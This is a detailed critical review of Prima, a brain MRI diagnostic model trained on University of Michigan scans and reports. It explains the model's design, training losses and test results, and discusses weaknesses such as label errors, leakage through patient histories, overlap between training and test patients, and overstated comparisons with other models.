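The labels for most diagnoses are very unlikely to be that bad. If 60% of the positive labels were false and unrelated to the images, even a perfect model would score an AUROC of only about 70%, and Prima's mean is 92.0%. The six errors may well have been borderline cases, such as a slightly low cerebellum, and GPT-4 probably handles a plain "no Chiari malformation" much better than 8% suggests. The labels for a few of the 52 diagnoses could still be poor despite the good mean.

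Labels taken from reports can be wrong even if GPT-4 reads the reports perfectly, because radiologists don't write down everything they see. A radiologist checking whether a brain tumor has grown may not mention a harmless cyst that has been there for years, and the study will then be labeled negative for the cyst although it is plainly visible. The check couldn't detect such errors because it tested only how well GPT-4 classified reports. Having specialists label the images themselves, as Wood and colleagues did for their test, avoids the problem but would be very expensive for 221,147 studies.

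A radiologist can also be wrong or unsure. Doctors usually need a tissue sample to confirm the type of a brain tumor, and the result may arrive days after the report. If the report says "glioma or lymphoma", each diagnosis still gets a yes-or-no label, and the later laboratory result doesn't correct it. Prima therefore learned to predict a radiologist's opinion at the time of the scan.

That opinion is still very useful because the radiologist knew the patient's history and could often compare the scan with earlier ones. Someone labeling the images alone would lack that knowledge. The difference between a report and the truth is probably small for plainly visible findings, such as a catheter or a large hemorrhage, but it matters more for tumor types and for early or subtle disease.

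Outside researchers would have trouble measuring these errors because the scans are not public, to protect patient privacy. Lyu and colleagues say the university can share them only for non-commercial academic work, after considering each request.

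## How Prima was designed and trained

An average Michigan study contains more than 100 million brightness values at 256 by 256 pixels per slice, too many to process at once. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained Prima in three stages, keeping the result of each stage fixed during the next. First, a network learned to compress small blocks of the images. Two more networks then learned to combine the compressed blocks into one embedding for the whole study, by matching scans with reports. Finally, small classifiers called probes learned to predict diagnoses and other results from that embedding.

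Lyu and colleagues had already described this design in February 2025. By December they had added patients' histories as an extra input.

### Compressing the images

Prima cuts each sequence into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, four slices deep, so each block holds 4,096 brightness values. Each four-slice layer contains 64 blocks, so a sequence of 36 slices has nine layers and 576 blocks.

The group compressed each block to 256 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. The first half, the encoder, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the block to detect patterns such as edges and textures. It reduces the block to a grid of 8 × 8 × 2 points with two numbers at each point, or 256 in total. The second half, the decoder, estimates the original 4,096 values from those numbers. Training reduces the average absolute difference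 between the original and reconstructed blocks. If the two are close, the 256 numbers must contain most of the information in the original. After training, Prima uses only the encoder.

The encoder and decoder are linked by a codebook, a learned list of 8,192 standard entries. Before decoding, the network replaces the encoder's output *z* with the entry *e* that minimizes the distance ‖*z* − *e*‖. This rounding is called vector quantization, which gives the vector-quantized variational autoencoder its name. The group chose this method because the same anatomy and the same kinds of damage recur from patient to patient, so a limited set of standard patterns should describe most brains fairly well. Larger codebooks gave better reconstructions.

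The published formula matches a block's whole list of 256 numbers to a single codebook entry, which would limit the decoder to 8,192 different blocks and make its output very coarse. The group's reconstructions look almost identical to the originals, so the rounding probably happens separately at each point of the grid, as is usual with this method. The later stages receive the encoder's 256 numbers from before the rounding, so the codebook affects Prima only indirectly, by training the encoder to produce outputs close to its entries.

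Scanners can slice the head horizontally, from front to back or from side to side, so the thin side of a block may point in any of three directions. During training, the group randomly swapped the axes of the blocks so that a piece of tissue would get nearly the same 256 numbers whichever way the scanner had sliced it. The swapping also reduced the reconstruction error.

The group calls the compressed blocks volume tokens, after the word fragments, or tokens, that language models process. UM-220K contains 3.2 billion of them, or about 14,500 per study and 570 per sequence. Lyu and colleagues note that cutting a sequence into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 can produce over 32,000 tokens, though this extreme case requires a sequence of 256 slices. If those slices are 1 millimeter thick, Prima's preparation merges them into 64 slices of 4 millimeters, and its larger blocks then give 1,024 tokens. This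 is a 32-fold reduction, but a factor of four comes from merging slices, which loses detail.

The compression could also lose detail. The autoencoder was trained to reproduce images without any information about which parts matter to a doctor. Blurring a lesion a few pixels wide would add little to the reconstruction error, so training would do little to prevent it. The group's examples show only subtle differences between original and rebuilt images, but there are too few to establish how often very small lesions are preserved.

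### From tokens to one embedding

The next stage uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with information from the other tokens, in proportions that the network calculates from the tokens themselves. This lets the network relate distant parts of an image, such as the two halves of the brain.

Attention does not by itself account for position, so the group attached 30 numbers to each token to encode its block's place in the sequence and three more to mark the direction of slicing. Prima also discards blocks that contain only dark background.

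The position numbers describe a place in the image, so if a scan covers only part of the head, as scans of the inner ear do, the same numbers refer to different anatomy than in a scan of the whole head. Lyu and colleagues found that Prima can perform poorly on such partial scans, and they think this is the reason.

Attention takes a lot of computation because every token interacts with every other. With 14,500 tokens in one pool, each layer would calculate about 210 million interactions. Prima reduces this number by working in two steps, first within each sequence and then across sequences. Processing 25 sequences of 570 tokens separately takes only about 8 million interactions per layer.

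The sequence transformer has 15 layers and processes one sequence at a time. Along with the volume tokens, it receives 20 registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Training sets their starting values, and they gather information about the whole sequence as they pass through the layers. The network then joins the 20 registers and reduces them to a list of 1,024 numbers.

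It also receives the name of the sequence, such as "AX_T2", because the same brightness can mean different things in different sequences. Fluid, for example, is white on T2 and dark on T1. Technicians and scanner software write these names in many ways, so a small separate transformer reads them character by character. The researchers first trained this transformer to match names with images. Afterward, it grouped names by sequence type and slice direction, even though the researchers had not provided the meanings of the abbreviations.

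Prima uses one sequence transformer for every type of sequence. The London system had eight separate networks, which required identifying each sequence's type in advance. With a shared network, what Prima learns about the shape of a tumor on one type of image can also help with another, and a rare sequence doesn't need its own network.

The study transformer, which has four layers, then combines the sequences. It receives one token for each sequence, ten registers of its own and the name of the study, such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST". Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, the same network can process a study with four sequences or thirty. The output for each register is a list of 1,024 numbers, and the ten lists together form the study's embedding of 10,240 numbers.

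Unlike the London system, Prima can therefore relate what different sequences show, but only after compressing each one into 1,024 numbers. The study transformer can match a bright patch on FLAIR with one on the diffusion image only if the numbers for both sequences still encode the patch's location.

Together, the two transformers have 56.6 million parameters, not counting the autoencoder or the language model that processes the reports. That is very small by the standards of current AI models.

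### Matching scans with reports

Lyu and colleagues trained the transformers with CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), a method OpenAI had developed using pictures and captions from the internet. They used the shortened radiology reports in place of captions.

A language model turns each report into an embedding. The group started with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and trained it to predict the next word in Michigan's radiology reports. This made the later matching more efficient. The group also found that Prima learned much less well if they didn't keep training the language model during the matching.

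Each training step uses a batch of *k* studies and their *k* reports. The networks reduce each study and each report to 128 numbers. Prima then calculates the similarity of each study to each report with the same cosine measure as the London system. Training adjusts the networks to make the similarity high for matching pairs and low for all others.

Here is an invented batch of three:

| | Report A: meningioma | Report B: large stroke | Report C: brain abscess |
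|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scan B | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| Scan C | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.7** |

The correct pairs are on the diagonal. For each scan, the method converts the three similarities into shares that add up to one. It multiplies each similarity by a number *t*, takes the exponential and divides by the total for the row. With *t* = 10, scan A's own report gets a share of 99%. Scan B's own report gets only 71%, and the report on the abscess gets 26%.

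The loss for a scan is minus the natural logarithm of the share that goes to the correct report. It is almost zero for scan A and 0.35 for scan B, so most of the pressure to improve comes from scan B. To reduce the loss, the networks have to find something in the images that separates a stroke from an abscess. The method also makes the same calculation down the columns, where each report has to find its scan. With *s*ᵢⱼ as the similarity of scan *i* to report *j*, the whole loss is

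L(match) = −(1/*k*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*t* *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* *s*ᵢⱼ) ] − (1/*k*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*t* *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* *s*ⱼᵢ) ]

The rows of the example contribute 0.122 and the columns 0.075, for a total of 0.197. If the networks had learned nothing and all nine similarities were equal, the total would be 2.20. The number *t* controls how strongly the method reacts to small differences, and training adjusts it along with the other parameters.

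This method needs no list of diagnoses. Prima can learn to recognize findings that aren't among the 52 labels, such as cysts in the sinuses, because any finding mentioned in a report can help to identify the right scan. But the training does little to teach Prima about anything that the shortened reports leave out.

The method also assumes that each report fits only one scan in the batch, which is often false. Reports on studies without a significant abnormality are practically interchangeable. If a batch contains eight healthy patients, the loss pushes each scan away from seven reports that also describe it well. The group therefore showed Prima the abnormal studies four times as often, which reduced the share of normal studies from 40% to about 14%, or from eight to about three in a batch of 20. Reports of very common abnormalities, such as small-vessel disease in older patients, can also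 be nearly identical, and this change doesn't help with those.

The group also varied the training data between steps. They shuffled the points in the reports, removed some volume tokens or whole sequences, and sometimes replaced a sequence's name with "unk", for unknown. These changes make it harder for Prima to memorize particular studies. They also prepare it for real studies in which a sequence is missing or badly labeled.

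### Keeping a patient's sequences together

The matching loss gives the sequence transformer only indirect guidance, because one report covers about 25 sequences and often doesn't indicate which one shows the problem. Lyu and colleagues added a second loss that needs no report. All the sequences in a study show the same patient's anatomy and often the same damage, so their embeddings should be more similar to each other than to those of other patients.

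For a sequence *a*, the loss is

L(*a*) = −log [ Σ exp(*s*ₐᵦ / τ) over sequences *b* of the same study ÷ Σ exp(*s*ₐᵦ / τ) over all sequences *b* in the batch ]

where *s*ₐᵦ is again a cosine similarity and τ is an adjustable number that starts at 0.1. Suppose a batch contains two patients with two sequences each. One patient's T1 sequence has a similarity of 0.6 to the same patient's T2 sequence, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the other patient's sequences. Leaving out the comparison of the T1 sequence with itself, as the group's code does, the patient's own T2 sequence gets about 98% of the total, and the loss is only 0.02.

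The group averages this over the sequences in each study and then over the studies in the batch, which gives what they call the patient discrimination loss. The full training objective is

L = L(match) + 0.03 × L(patient)

The small weight makes sense because sequences of the same head should differ in some ways. A fresh stroke may be obvious on the diffusion image and barely visible on T1. If the patient loss dominated, the model could reduce it most easily by keeping only what all the sequences share, such as the shape of the skull, and discarding information about the stroke.

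With the patient loss, Prima reached the same level of matching in about a fifth of the training steps. The group measured this on 254 studies held out of training, by counting how often the correct report was among the five most similar. That speedup matters a great deal in a training run that took about 50 days. But the group gives no AUROC for a version trained without the patient loss, and such a version might eventually have reached the same accuracy.

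### From the embedding to a diagnosis

After the matching, Prima can produce an embedding for any study, but it doesn't yet give diagnoses. In the third stage, the group froze the transformers and trained a probe, a three-layer network that turns the embedding into 52 scores between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on the yes-or-no labels that GPT-4 had extracted from the reports. Separate probes predict urgency, referrals and the patient's age from the same images.

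Probes are small and quick to train, so adding a new task doesn't require another 50 days of training. But a probe can use only what is already in the embedding. If the transformers discarded the signs of some disease because reports rarely mention them, a probe can't recover them.

Because one probe predicts all 52 diagnoses together, it can learn which ones tend to occur together, such as enlarged fluid chambers and a catheter that drains them. Rare diagnoses need special treatment, since a probe could otherwise do well by answering "no" every time. The group therefore gave each positive case a weight equal to the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones. For one diagnosis, with label *y* (1 for yes, 0 for no), score *p* and weight *w*, the loss is

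−[ *w* *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

For Dandy–Walker malformation, which has 335 positive studies, the weight is 659, so missing one real case carries the same penalty as raising 659 equally confident false alarms.

Because of the weighting, the scores can't be read directly as probabilities. If *q* is the real probability that the patient has the condition and *w* is the weight, the score *p* that minimizes the loss satisfies *p*/(1 − *p*) = *w* × *q*/(1 − *q*). A score of 0.9 for Dandy–Walker malformation would then correspond to a real probability of about 1.3%. For a condition that affects one patient in five, the weight is 4, and the same score would correspond to 69%. The weighting doesn't affect AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of patients within each diagnosis.

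### Adding the patient's history

In the December 2025 version, the group gave the probe some of the information a radiologist gets from the referring doctor. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the patient's history and the reason for the scan. Another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, turned this text into 1,536 numbers. The group added these to the 10,240 numbers from the images and trained a new probe on all 11,776. The mean AUROC rose by about two percentage points.

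Prima adds the patient's history only after the transformers have processed the images. A radiologist who read a note about hearing loss would examine the nerves of the ear more closely. In Prima, the note can't change how the transformers process the images, only how the probe uses the resulting embedding.

The source of the history is also unclear. The preprint's main text refers to the electronic medical record, but the methods section describes extracting the history from the radiology report. A hospital that ran Prima before a radiologist had read the scan would have no report, so it would have to use the referring doctor's request, which may be shorter or differently worded.

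Sometimes the history also includes the diagnosis. According to the history in his report, the 73-year-old man's lung cancer had already spread to his brain, and brain metastasis is one of the 52 diagnoses. Using this information is legitimate because a radiologist would have it too. But some of the improvement may come from patients whose diagnosis was already known, and that would not help a tool for finding new disease.

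### Which design choices mattered

Researchers often test a design by removing or replacing one part and measuring how much worse the result gets, a procedure known as ablation. Lyu and colleagues did this for several parts of Prima, using only the images and no patient histories. All the results are mean AUROCs over the 52 diagnoses in the test year:

| Version | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prima, images only | 90.1% |
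| Without sequence names | 89.9% |
| Without the study description | 89.3% |
| Trained on full reports | 87.5% |
| Flat transformer | 85.6% |
| Plain flat transformer | 84.1% |
| 3D convolutional network | 79.4% |
| 2D convolutional network | 74.9% |

The names of sequences and studies make little difference to Prima's performance. A network can presumably tell T1 from T2 by the images alone, as a radiologist can. This should make it easier to use Prima at other hospitals, which name their sequences differently. The 0.2-point gap for sequence names is too small to mean much, because the group gives only one result for each design and another training run might have come out slightly differently.

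The flat transformer pools the volume tokens from all sequences and processes them with 15 layers. In principle it is more flexible than Prima, because it can compare any spot on one sequence directly with any spot on another, but it did 4.5 points worse. The plain version, which appears only in the December 2025 preprint, also lacks the names, the patient loss and the random removal of tokens and sequences. According to the group, it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training studies that didn't carry over to new ones, because nothing in its design reflected how a study divides into sequences. This supports the two-step design fairly well. A flat transformer might learn that structure with enough data, but 221,147 studies were apparently not enough.

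The low scores for the convolutional networks are less informative. The 2D version encodes each slice separately and then feeds the results into the same two transformers, while the 3D version encodes a whole sequence at once and uses only the study transformer. Both have to process the original images during the matching, whereas Prima needs only its saved tokens, so the group had to keep the convolutional networks small enough to fit into memory. The comparison shows that compressing the images in advance is a good use of limited hardware, but not that convolutional networks are inherently worse at reading MRI scans. A laboratory with more memory might find a much smaller gap.

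Zhao and colleagues, including members of the Michigan group, later built a similar hierarchy into another model's attention steps, so they seem to have thought the basic idea was worth keeping.

### More data and longer training

To see how much the size of the archive mattered, the group trained Prima on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of UM-220K (22,114 to 221,147 studies). Performance in both matching scans with reports and diagnosis improved at each step and was still rising at the full size. The group reduced the data for the transformers and the probe together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more scans for the embedding and how much from more labels for the probe. This matters because another hospital could train a new probe on its own labels far more easily than it could repeat the training that matched scans with reports.

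Longer training also helped. Lyu and colleagues divided the test year's studies into 294 groups of 100 and measured how often Prima matched a study with the right report among the 100. The share of correct matches was still increasing after 50 days of training. They conclude that performance "will continue to improve" with more data and computing power, and call the increase "unbounded". Continued improvement is plausible for at least one more doubling, but "unbounded" goes too far, since a curve that is still rising at its last point can level off soon afterwards. AUROC can't exceed 100%, and errors in the labels probably make the practical limit lower.

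Collecting more data at Michigan would also take time, since its archive doubles only about every six years. Adding scans from other health systems would be faster and would include different scanners, patients and reporting styles.

Training Prima took a modest amount of computing power. The final run used one machine with eight L40S processors, a type of Nvidia chip with 48 gigabytes of memory, for about 50 days, or roughly 9,600 processor-hours. Training the language model on reports and the name reader on sequence names took about another day each. The university had six such machines for the project, so the group could try different designs in parallel, and developing Prima therefore took much more computing power in total than the final run.

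Running the finished model takes far less computing than training it. One L40S processor analyzed all 29,438 studies in the test set in about 75 minutes, or more than six studies per second. (Counts of the test set vary by a few studies within the preprint.) This is much faster than the group's figure of "under three seconds" per study, perhaps because many studies were processed together or because the images were already in compressed form. At either speed, one processor could keep up with all of Michigan's brain MRI studies, which average about 80 a day.

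## Testing diagnosis on a year of patients, June 2023 to May 2024

Lyu and colleagues tested Prima's diagnoses on the brain MRI studies that the health system performed from June 1, 2023 to May 30, 2024. The training archive ended on May 30, 2023, so every test scan was newer than every training scan. Testing on newer scans is closer to real use than holding back a random part of the archive, because a hospital always uses a model on scans taken after its training, including some from new scanners.

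Prima worked from stored scans, and its scores did not affect anyone's care. Lyu and colleagues compared the scores with labels that a language model had extracted from the radiologists' reports. They called the study "prospective" in February 2025 but changed this to "clinical" and "offline" in the December version. The later terms fit better because the researchers only analyzed records that the hospital had made for its own purposes.

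The December version gives 29,435 as the number of patients in one place and the number of MRI studies in another. It must be the number of studies, at least approximately, because many patients have more than one scan in a year. The group applied the same criteria as for the training data, which require a radiology report and at least two sequences, although it writes that it included everyone "without exclusion". A scan that a patient abandoned after one sequence would not count against Prima.

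The group also used the test year to compare Prima with the alternative designs described above. If those results influenced the choice of design, the final score is too high, because the group picked the version that happened to suit these patients. The effect is probably tiny, because there were only eight versions and nearly 30,000 studies.

### How many studies the test needed

The group calculated in advance that it needed at least 22,338 studies. Its benchmark was the network by Gauriau and colleagues, which had separated normal from abnormal scans with an AUROC of 0.78. The calculation treats 0.78 as a success rate, like the share of patients whom a drug cures, and imagines a trial with two groups of patients, one for each system. The standard formula for the size of each group is

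*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2 × 0.78 × (1 − 0.78) / 0.02²

Here 0.02 is the smallest difference that matters, *z*₁ = 2.326 limits the risk of a false positive result to 1%, and *z*₂ = 1.282 gives the trial a 90% chance of success. This comes to 11,169 patients per group, or 22,338 in total.

The group describes this as a calculation for a superiority trial, which tries to prove that a new system is better by more than a set margin. But the calculation assumed that Prima and Gauriau's network were equally good, in which case no number of patients could prove Prima better. The figure only makes sense as the number needed to show that Prima is no more than two points worse. Prima's test also had no second group of patients, and its main result was a mean over 52 diagnoses, not a measure of how well it sorted normal scans from abnormal ones.

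A test set of more than 22,338 studies therefore doesn't guarantee precise results for each diagnosis, because precision depends mostly on how many patients have the condition. If Dandy–Walker malformation was as common in the test year as in the training data, about 45 of the test studies showed it. An AUROC of 90% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, compared with just over one point for a condition with 1,000 positive studies. The mean AUROC over all 52 diagnoses is much more reliable than the AUROC for any rare diagnosis.

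### Results by diagnosis

Prima's mean AUROC was 90.1% from the images alone and 92.0% with the patient's history added. Lyu and colleagues report the second figure in the journal abstract. The preprint gives it with "± 5.5%", which is apparently the spread among the 52 diagnoses rather than a margin of error.

With the history, Lyu and colleagues got the best result for high-grade gliomas (fast-growing brain tumors), at 99.7%, and the worst for arachnoid cysts, at 78.3%. From the images alone, results in the February version ranged from 76.4% for arachnoid cysts to 98.5% for Dandy–Walker malformation.

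The group also averaged the results by type of disease:

| Group | Examples | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Dandy–Walker malformation | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory | Multiple sclerosis | 95.2% |
| Pediatric tumors | Medulloblastoma, ependymoma | 95.0% |
| Spine | Fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord | 94.3% |
| Surgical | Catheter, opening in the skull | 93.5% |
| Adult tumors | Glioma, meningioma | 92.3% |
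| Ventricular | Enlarged fluid chambers | 90.6% |
| Structural | Midline shift, swelling | 89.0% |
| Around the pituitary gland | Pituitary adenoma | 88.9% |
| Blocked blood vessels | Large-vessel and lacunar stroke | 88.5% |
| Bleeding | Hemorrhage inside the skull | 87.7% |
| Trauma | Bruised brain, subdural hematoma | 86.6% |
| Malformed blood vessels | Aneurysm, cavernoma | 85.3% |
| Infections | Brain abscess, viral encephalitis | 85.0% |
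| Cysts | Arachnoid cyst, colloid cyst | 77.5% |

(Weighted by the number of diagnoses in each group, these figures average 90.1%, so they come from the version that sees only images.)

Most of the emergencies are in the lower half of the table. Prima scores between 85 and 89% on strokes, bleeds, head injuries and infections, which is a drawback for a tool meant to find urgent cases. This may be because the labels cover a wide range of cases. "Intracranial hemorrhage" can mean a large fresh bleed or a small old one, and small ones are harder to see. If so, Prima may do better on the dangerous cases than it does on average, but the group doesn't break the results down by severity.

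The high scores for developmental conditions and pediatric tumors may be due to the patients' age. These conditions appear mostly in children, whose brains look different from adults' brains. A model can rank a child with a tumor above most other patients partly by recognizing a child's brain.

A high AUROC also doesn't prove that Prima can tell similar diseases apart. For any one type of tumor, most of the patients who don't have that type have no tumor at all. Suppose 10% of them have another type, and a model that can't distinguish between types gives every tumor the same high score and everything else a low one. It ranks a patient with the first type above the 90% without a tumor and level with the other 10%. Since a tie counts as half, the model's AUROC is 95%, the same as Prima's mean for pediatric tumors.

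Prima seems to confuse related diseases to some extent. The group compared each of Prima's 52 scores with all 52 labels and found that the scores for one brain tumor also tended to be high in patients with a different one. They take this as a sign that Prima has learned which diseases look alike, which is useful for a differential diagnosis. But treatment depends on the type of tumor, and the group doesn't give an AUROC calculated only among patients with tumors, which would show how well Prima tells the types apart.

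### Why cysts score so low

The result for arachnoid cysts is surprising because many are large and easy to see. Radiologists sometimes leave a harmless cyst out of the report, but the resulting missing labels can't explain much of the low score. Even if 1% of the studies labeled negative showed a cyst, the AUROC would fall by less than half a point, because the other 99% of the comparisons would still be valid.

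False positive labels would do more damage, but GPT-4 apparently made none for arachnoid cysts in the group's check of 100 reports. The most likely explanation is that Prima's embeddings contain little information about these cysts. Prima learned by matching scans with reports, and encoding something that reports often omit would have helped little with that task. The cysts also contain fluid that looks like the normal fluid around the brain.

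Colloid cysts are more worrying because they grow near the center of the brain and can suddenly block the flow of fluid, which can be fatal. If the group of cysts contains only these two types, as the list of diagnoses suggests, Prima's AUROC for colloid cysts from the images alone was about 79%.

### Calibration

A doctor who sees a score of 0.9 will probably take it to mean a 90% chance of disease. A model is well calibrated if its scores can be read this way. Lyu and colleagues sorted Prima's scores into bins one-tenth wide and compared the scores in each bin with the balanced accuracy of the predictions. They found a close match and concluded that Prima is well calibrated.

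Balanced accuracy gives patients with and without a condition equal total weight, however rare the condition is, so it measures performance as if half of the patients had it. The group trained the probe in a similar way, with extra weight on positive cases, so a high score for a rare disease can still mean a small chance that the patient has it. A hospital could correct the scores if it knew how common each condition was among its patients, but it shouldn't show doctors the raw scores as probabilities.

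The preprint also lists a table of further measures for each diagnosis but doesn't include it. Readers therefore can't tell how many false alarms Prima would raise if a hospital set the threshold low enough to catch, say, 95% of strokes.

### Errors the group examined

The group describes four situations in which Prima struggles:

- **Unusual sequences.** Prima recognized a tumor on the nerve for hearing and balance on an ordinary T1 image with contrast, but missed it on a specialized scan of the inner ear. That type of scan is uncommon in the training data, and the tumor stood out poorly from the brain.
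- **Partial views.** Prima found a cyst near the pituitary gland on images of the whole brain, but can do worse on scans that cover only the area around the gland.
- **Mixed sequences.** Some scanners store two kinds of diffusion image in one stack, with the slices interleaved. In a patient with a severe head injury, Prima had trouble locating the areas without blood supply on such a stack. Its blocks are four slices deep, so a single block may contain both kinds of image.
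- **Dark lesions.** Prima found blood on the surface of the brain on a T1 image with contrast, but struggled on a type of T2 image where blood looks dark.

Prima's weakness with images that show blood as dark matters most for patients, because radiologists rely on these images to find small bleeds. This weakness may also contribute to the model's fairly low scores for hemorrhage and trauma.

These examples don't show how often Prima makes each kind of error. The group also gave Prima only one sequence at a time in this analysis. In normal use it receives the whole study, so it could miss a tumor on one sequence and still reach the right diagnosis from another. A review of a random sample of errors would be more informative and could show how many "false alarms" were real findings that the radiologist had missed or left out.

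### What the patient's history adds

Adding the history and the reason for the scan raised the mean AUROC by 1.9 points. Some of this gain is probably real diagnostic help. For example, an abscess and a tumor can look alike on a scan, and a fever makes the abscess more likely.

In other cases, the history states the diagnosis, as it does for the 73-year-old man whose cancer had already spread to his brain. Prima then gets credit for predicting a diagnosis it received as text.

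The labels make the problem worse because GPT-4 assigned them from the same reports, and the group doesn't mention removing the history section first. One sentence in the history could therefore provide both Prima's input and the label used to score its answer. If a patient's brain metastases had disappeared after treatment, GPT-4 could misread the history and still label the scan positive, and the test would count the same mistake by Prima as correct.

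The patient history may also have given Prima part of the answer it was supposed to predict. If GPT-4o-mini took the history from the finished radiology report, it may sometimes have copied one of the radiologist's findings by mistake. The group doesn't report any check of this step.

The results for individual diagnoses fit this concern, although they don't prove it. From the images alone, Prima put at least 1.5% of pairs in the wrong order for high-grade gliomas, since no diagnosis scored above 98.5%. With the history, the error rate fell to 0.3%, a reduction of at least four-fifths. For arachnoid cysts, it fell only from 23.6% to 21.7%. Patients with a high-grade glioma have frequent follow-up scans, and the request normally names the tumor, but doctors seldom order a scan because of a known arachnoid cyst.

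Training a probe on the histories alone would be a simple way to measure the problem, but the group doesn't report doing this. If the probe predicted brain metastases nearly as well as Prima does, most of the gain for that diagnosis would come from what doctors already knew. The group also doesn't report testing only patients without an earlier diagnosis, or using the request that the doctor wrote before the scan.

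The 90.1% figure is therefore the better estimate of how much Prima can work out from a scan. Patients with known disease still raise that figure, because many follow-up scans show the marks of earlier surgery. A cavity where a surgeon removed tissue, for example, makes a brain tumor easy to guess. Prima's performance on patients with a new illness, for whom a screening tool would help most, is unknown and may well be lower.

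### Patients in both the training and the test data

Some patients were almost certainly in both the training and test sets. Three filters account for every study the group dropped from its training archive, so it didn't remove patients for returning during the test year. It also doesn't describe removing returning patients from the test set.

The overlap is probably substantial. UM-220K has up to 51,000 more studies than patients, so about a fifth of its studies are repeat scans of patients already in the set. The share of returning patients in the test year was probably at least as high, because the archive covered two decades by then.

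This could raise the scores because Prima may recognize the patient as well as the disease. The shape of an adult's skull and the folds of the brain barely change in a year, and the patient loss trained Prima to detect what all the images of one head have in common. If the probe had learned to associate a particular head with multiple sclerosis, it could give the right answer a year later while relying little on signs of the disease in the new images.

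The group's check of Prima's embeddings has the same weakness. The group searched the training data for the studies most similar to those of test patients with Dandy–Walker malformation, and some of the matches may have been the same patients' earlier scans.

Researchers usually prevent this by putting all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) divides scans from New York University's hospitals this way. The Michigan group also kept patients separate when it tested a later model, as Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*.

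The overlap between training and test patients may have only a small effect on Prima's score, since a patient's condition often changes and most test patients were probably new. The group could easily measure the effect by recalculating the AUROC for patients with no earlier scan in the archive. The overlap matters less for use at Michigan, where many future patients will also have scans in the training data, than at other hospitals, where almost no patients would.

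### Comparison with other AI models

Lyu and colleagues compared Prima with three families of public models, released between 2021 and 2024. The first is CLIP and similar models, which measure how well an image matches a text, including two versions trained on medical images, PubMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. The second is LLaVA, which answers questions about images and also has a medical version. The third is Med-Flamingo, a medical model that can take in several images together with text. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to diagnose MRI scans.

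The first comparison was zero-shot, so the models had no training on the 52 labels. For each diagnosis, the group randomly chose up to 100 test studies with the condition and the same number without it. Most of the models accept only 2D images, so Hollon selected the type of sequence that best shows each disease, and the models received slices from that sequence.

For the CLIP family, the group measured how well each slice matched a sentence such as "A Brain MRI scan of a patient with meningioma" and kept the highest score. It asked the LLaVA models whether each slice showed the disease, divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and again kept the highest score. It gave Med-Flamingo all the slices at once, numbered, and then asked a similar question.

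Prima far outperformed all the other models, but the test also suited it far better. It could use every sequence in each MRI study, and it had been trained for 50 days to match this hospital's scans with their reports. The other models had never been trained to read a whole MRI study. However, the group tried several wordings for the CLIP and LLaVA models and reported the best one for each diagnosis, which gave those models a small advantage.

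The second comparison was fairer. The group used each CLIP-type model to turn every slice of a study into an embedding, averaged these embeddings, and trained the same kind of probe as Prima's on the UM-220K labels. It then tested the probes on the test year. These are the mean AUROCs, with Prima again using only images:

| Model | Zero-shot | With a probe trained on UM-220K |
|---|---|---|
| Prima | 75.7% | 90.1% |
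| BLIP-2 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| CLIP (large) | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| PubMedCLIP | 48.8% | 87.7% |
| CLIP (base) | 49.9% | 85.6% |

The other models did no better than guessing until they were trained on the labels. That training brought the best of them within 2.1 points of Prima, which gained 14 points from the labels.

The gap is surprisingly small given how crude the rival method is. BLIP-2 is a general model not designed for medicine, and averaging over all the slices dilutes a lesion that appears on only a few of them. It still did better than several versions of Prima that the group had trained from scratch, including the flat transformer at 85.6% and the version trained on full reports at 87.5%. A better way of combining the slices might narrow the gap further.

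Prima makes about a sixth fewer errors than BLIP-2, putting 9.9% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 12.0%. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since both figures come from the same patients and 52 diagnoses, but the group doesn't give a margin of error for it.

None of the other models received the patient's history, so their scores should be compared with the 90.1% Prima scored without it. If the history helped BLIP-2 as much as it helped Prima, BLIP-2 would reach about 90%. The journal abstract exaggerates Prima's lead by putting the 92.0% it scored with the history next to the word "outperforming".

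Lyu and colleagues exaggerated the lead much more in the February version, where they wrote that Prima beat all the other models "by over 30%" in AUROC. They described no zero-shot test of Prima and no probes for the other models, so they seem to have compared Prima's trained classifier with models that had no such training. In the December version, they dropped the claim and added the fairer test. In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025), which presents a later Michigan model, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues also gave the rival models classifiers trained on Michigan's data and tested them on scans from the same year.

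The evidence suggests that Prima reads brain MRI studies somewhat better than general and medical image models from 2021 to 2024, given the same labels. It doesn't show that Prima is better than other systems built for brain MRI. The comparison didn't include the most obvious rival, the London system by Wood and colleagues. That system's zero-shot scores of 81 to 94% on five conditions are higher than Prima's zero-shot mean of 75.7%, but the patients, labels and list of diseases were all different, so the scores don't establish which system is better.

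### No comparison with radiologists

No radiologist read the test scans alongside Prima. The test could not have measured human performance, because the correct answers came from the radiologists' own reports. By this standard, the radiologists could be marked wrong only where a label was extracted incorrectly from a report.

Prima's AUROC of 92.0% can't be compared directly with the accuracy of over 94% that Lyu and colleagues give for expert neuroradiologists, because an AUROC is not a rate of correct readings. The three studies they cite for the radiologists' figure examine diagnostic errors or disagreements between radiologists, and one of them is a review of CT scans. Radiologists also write a full account of the scan and can notice diseases that aren't among the 52.

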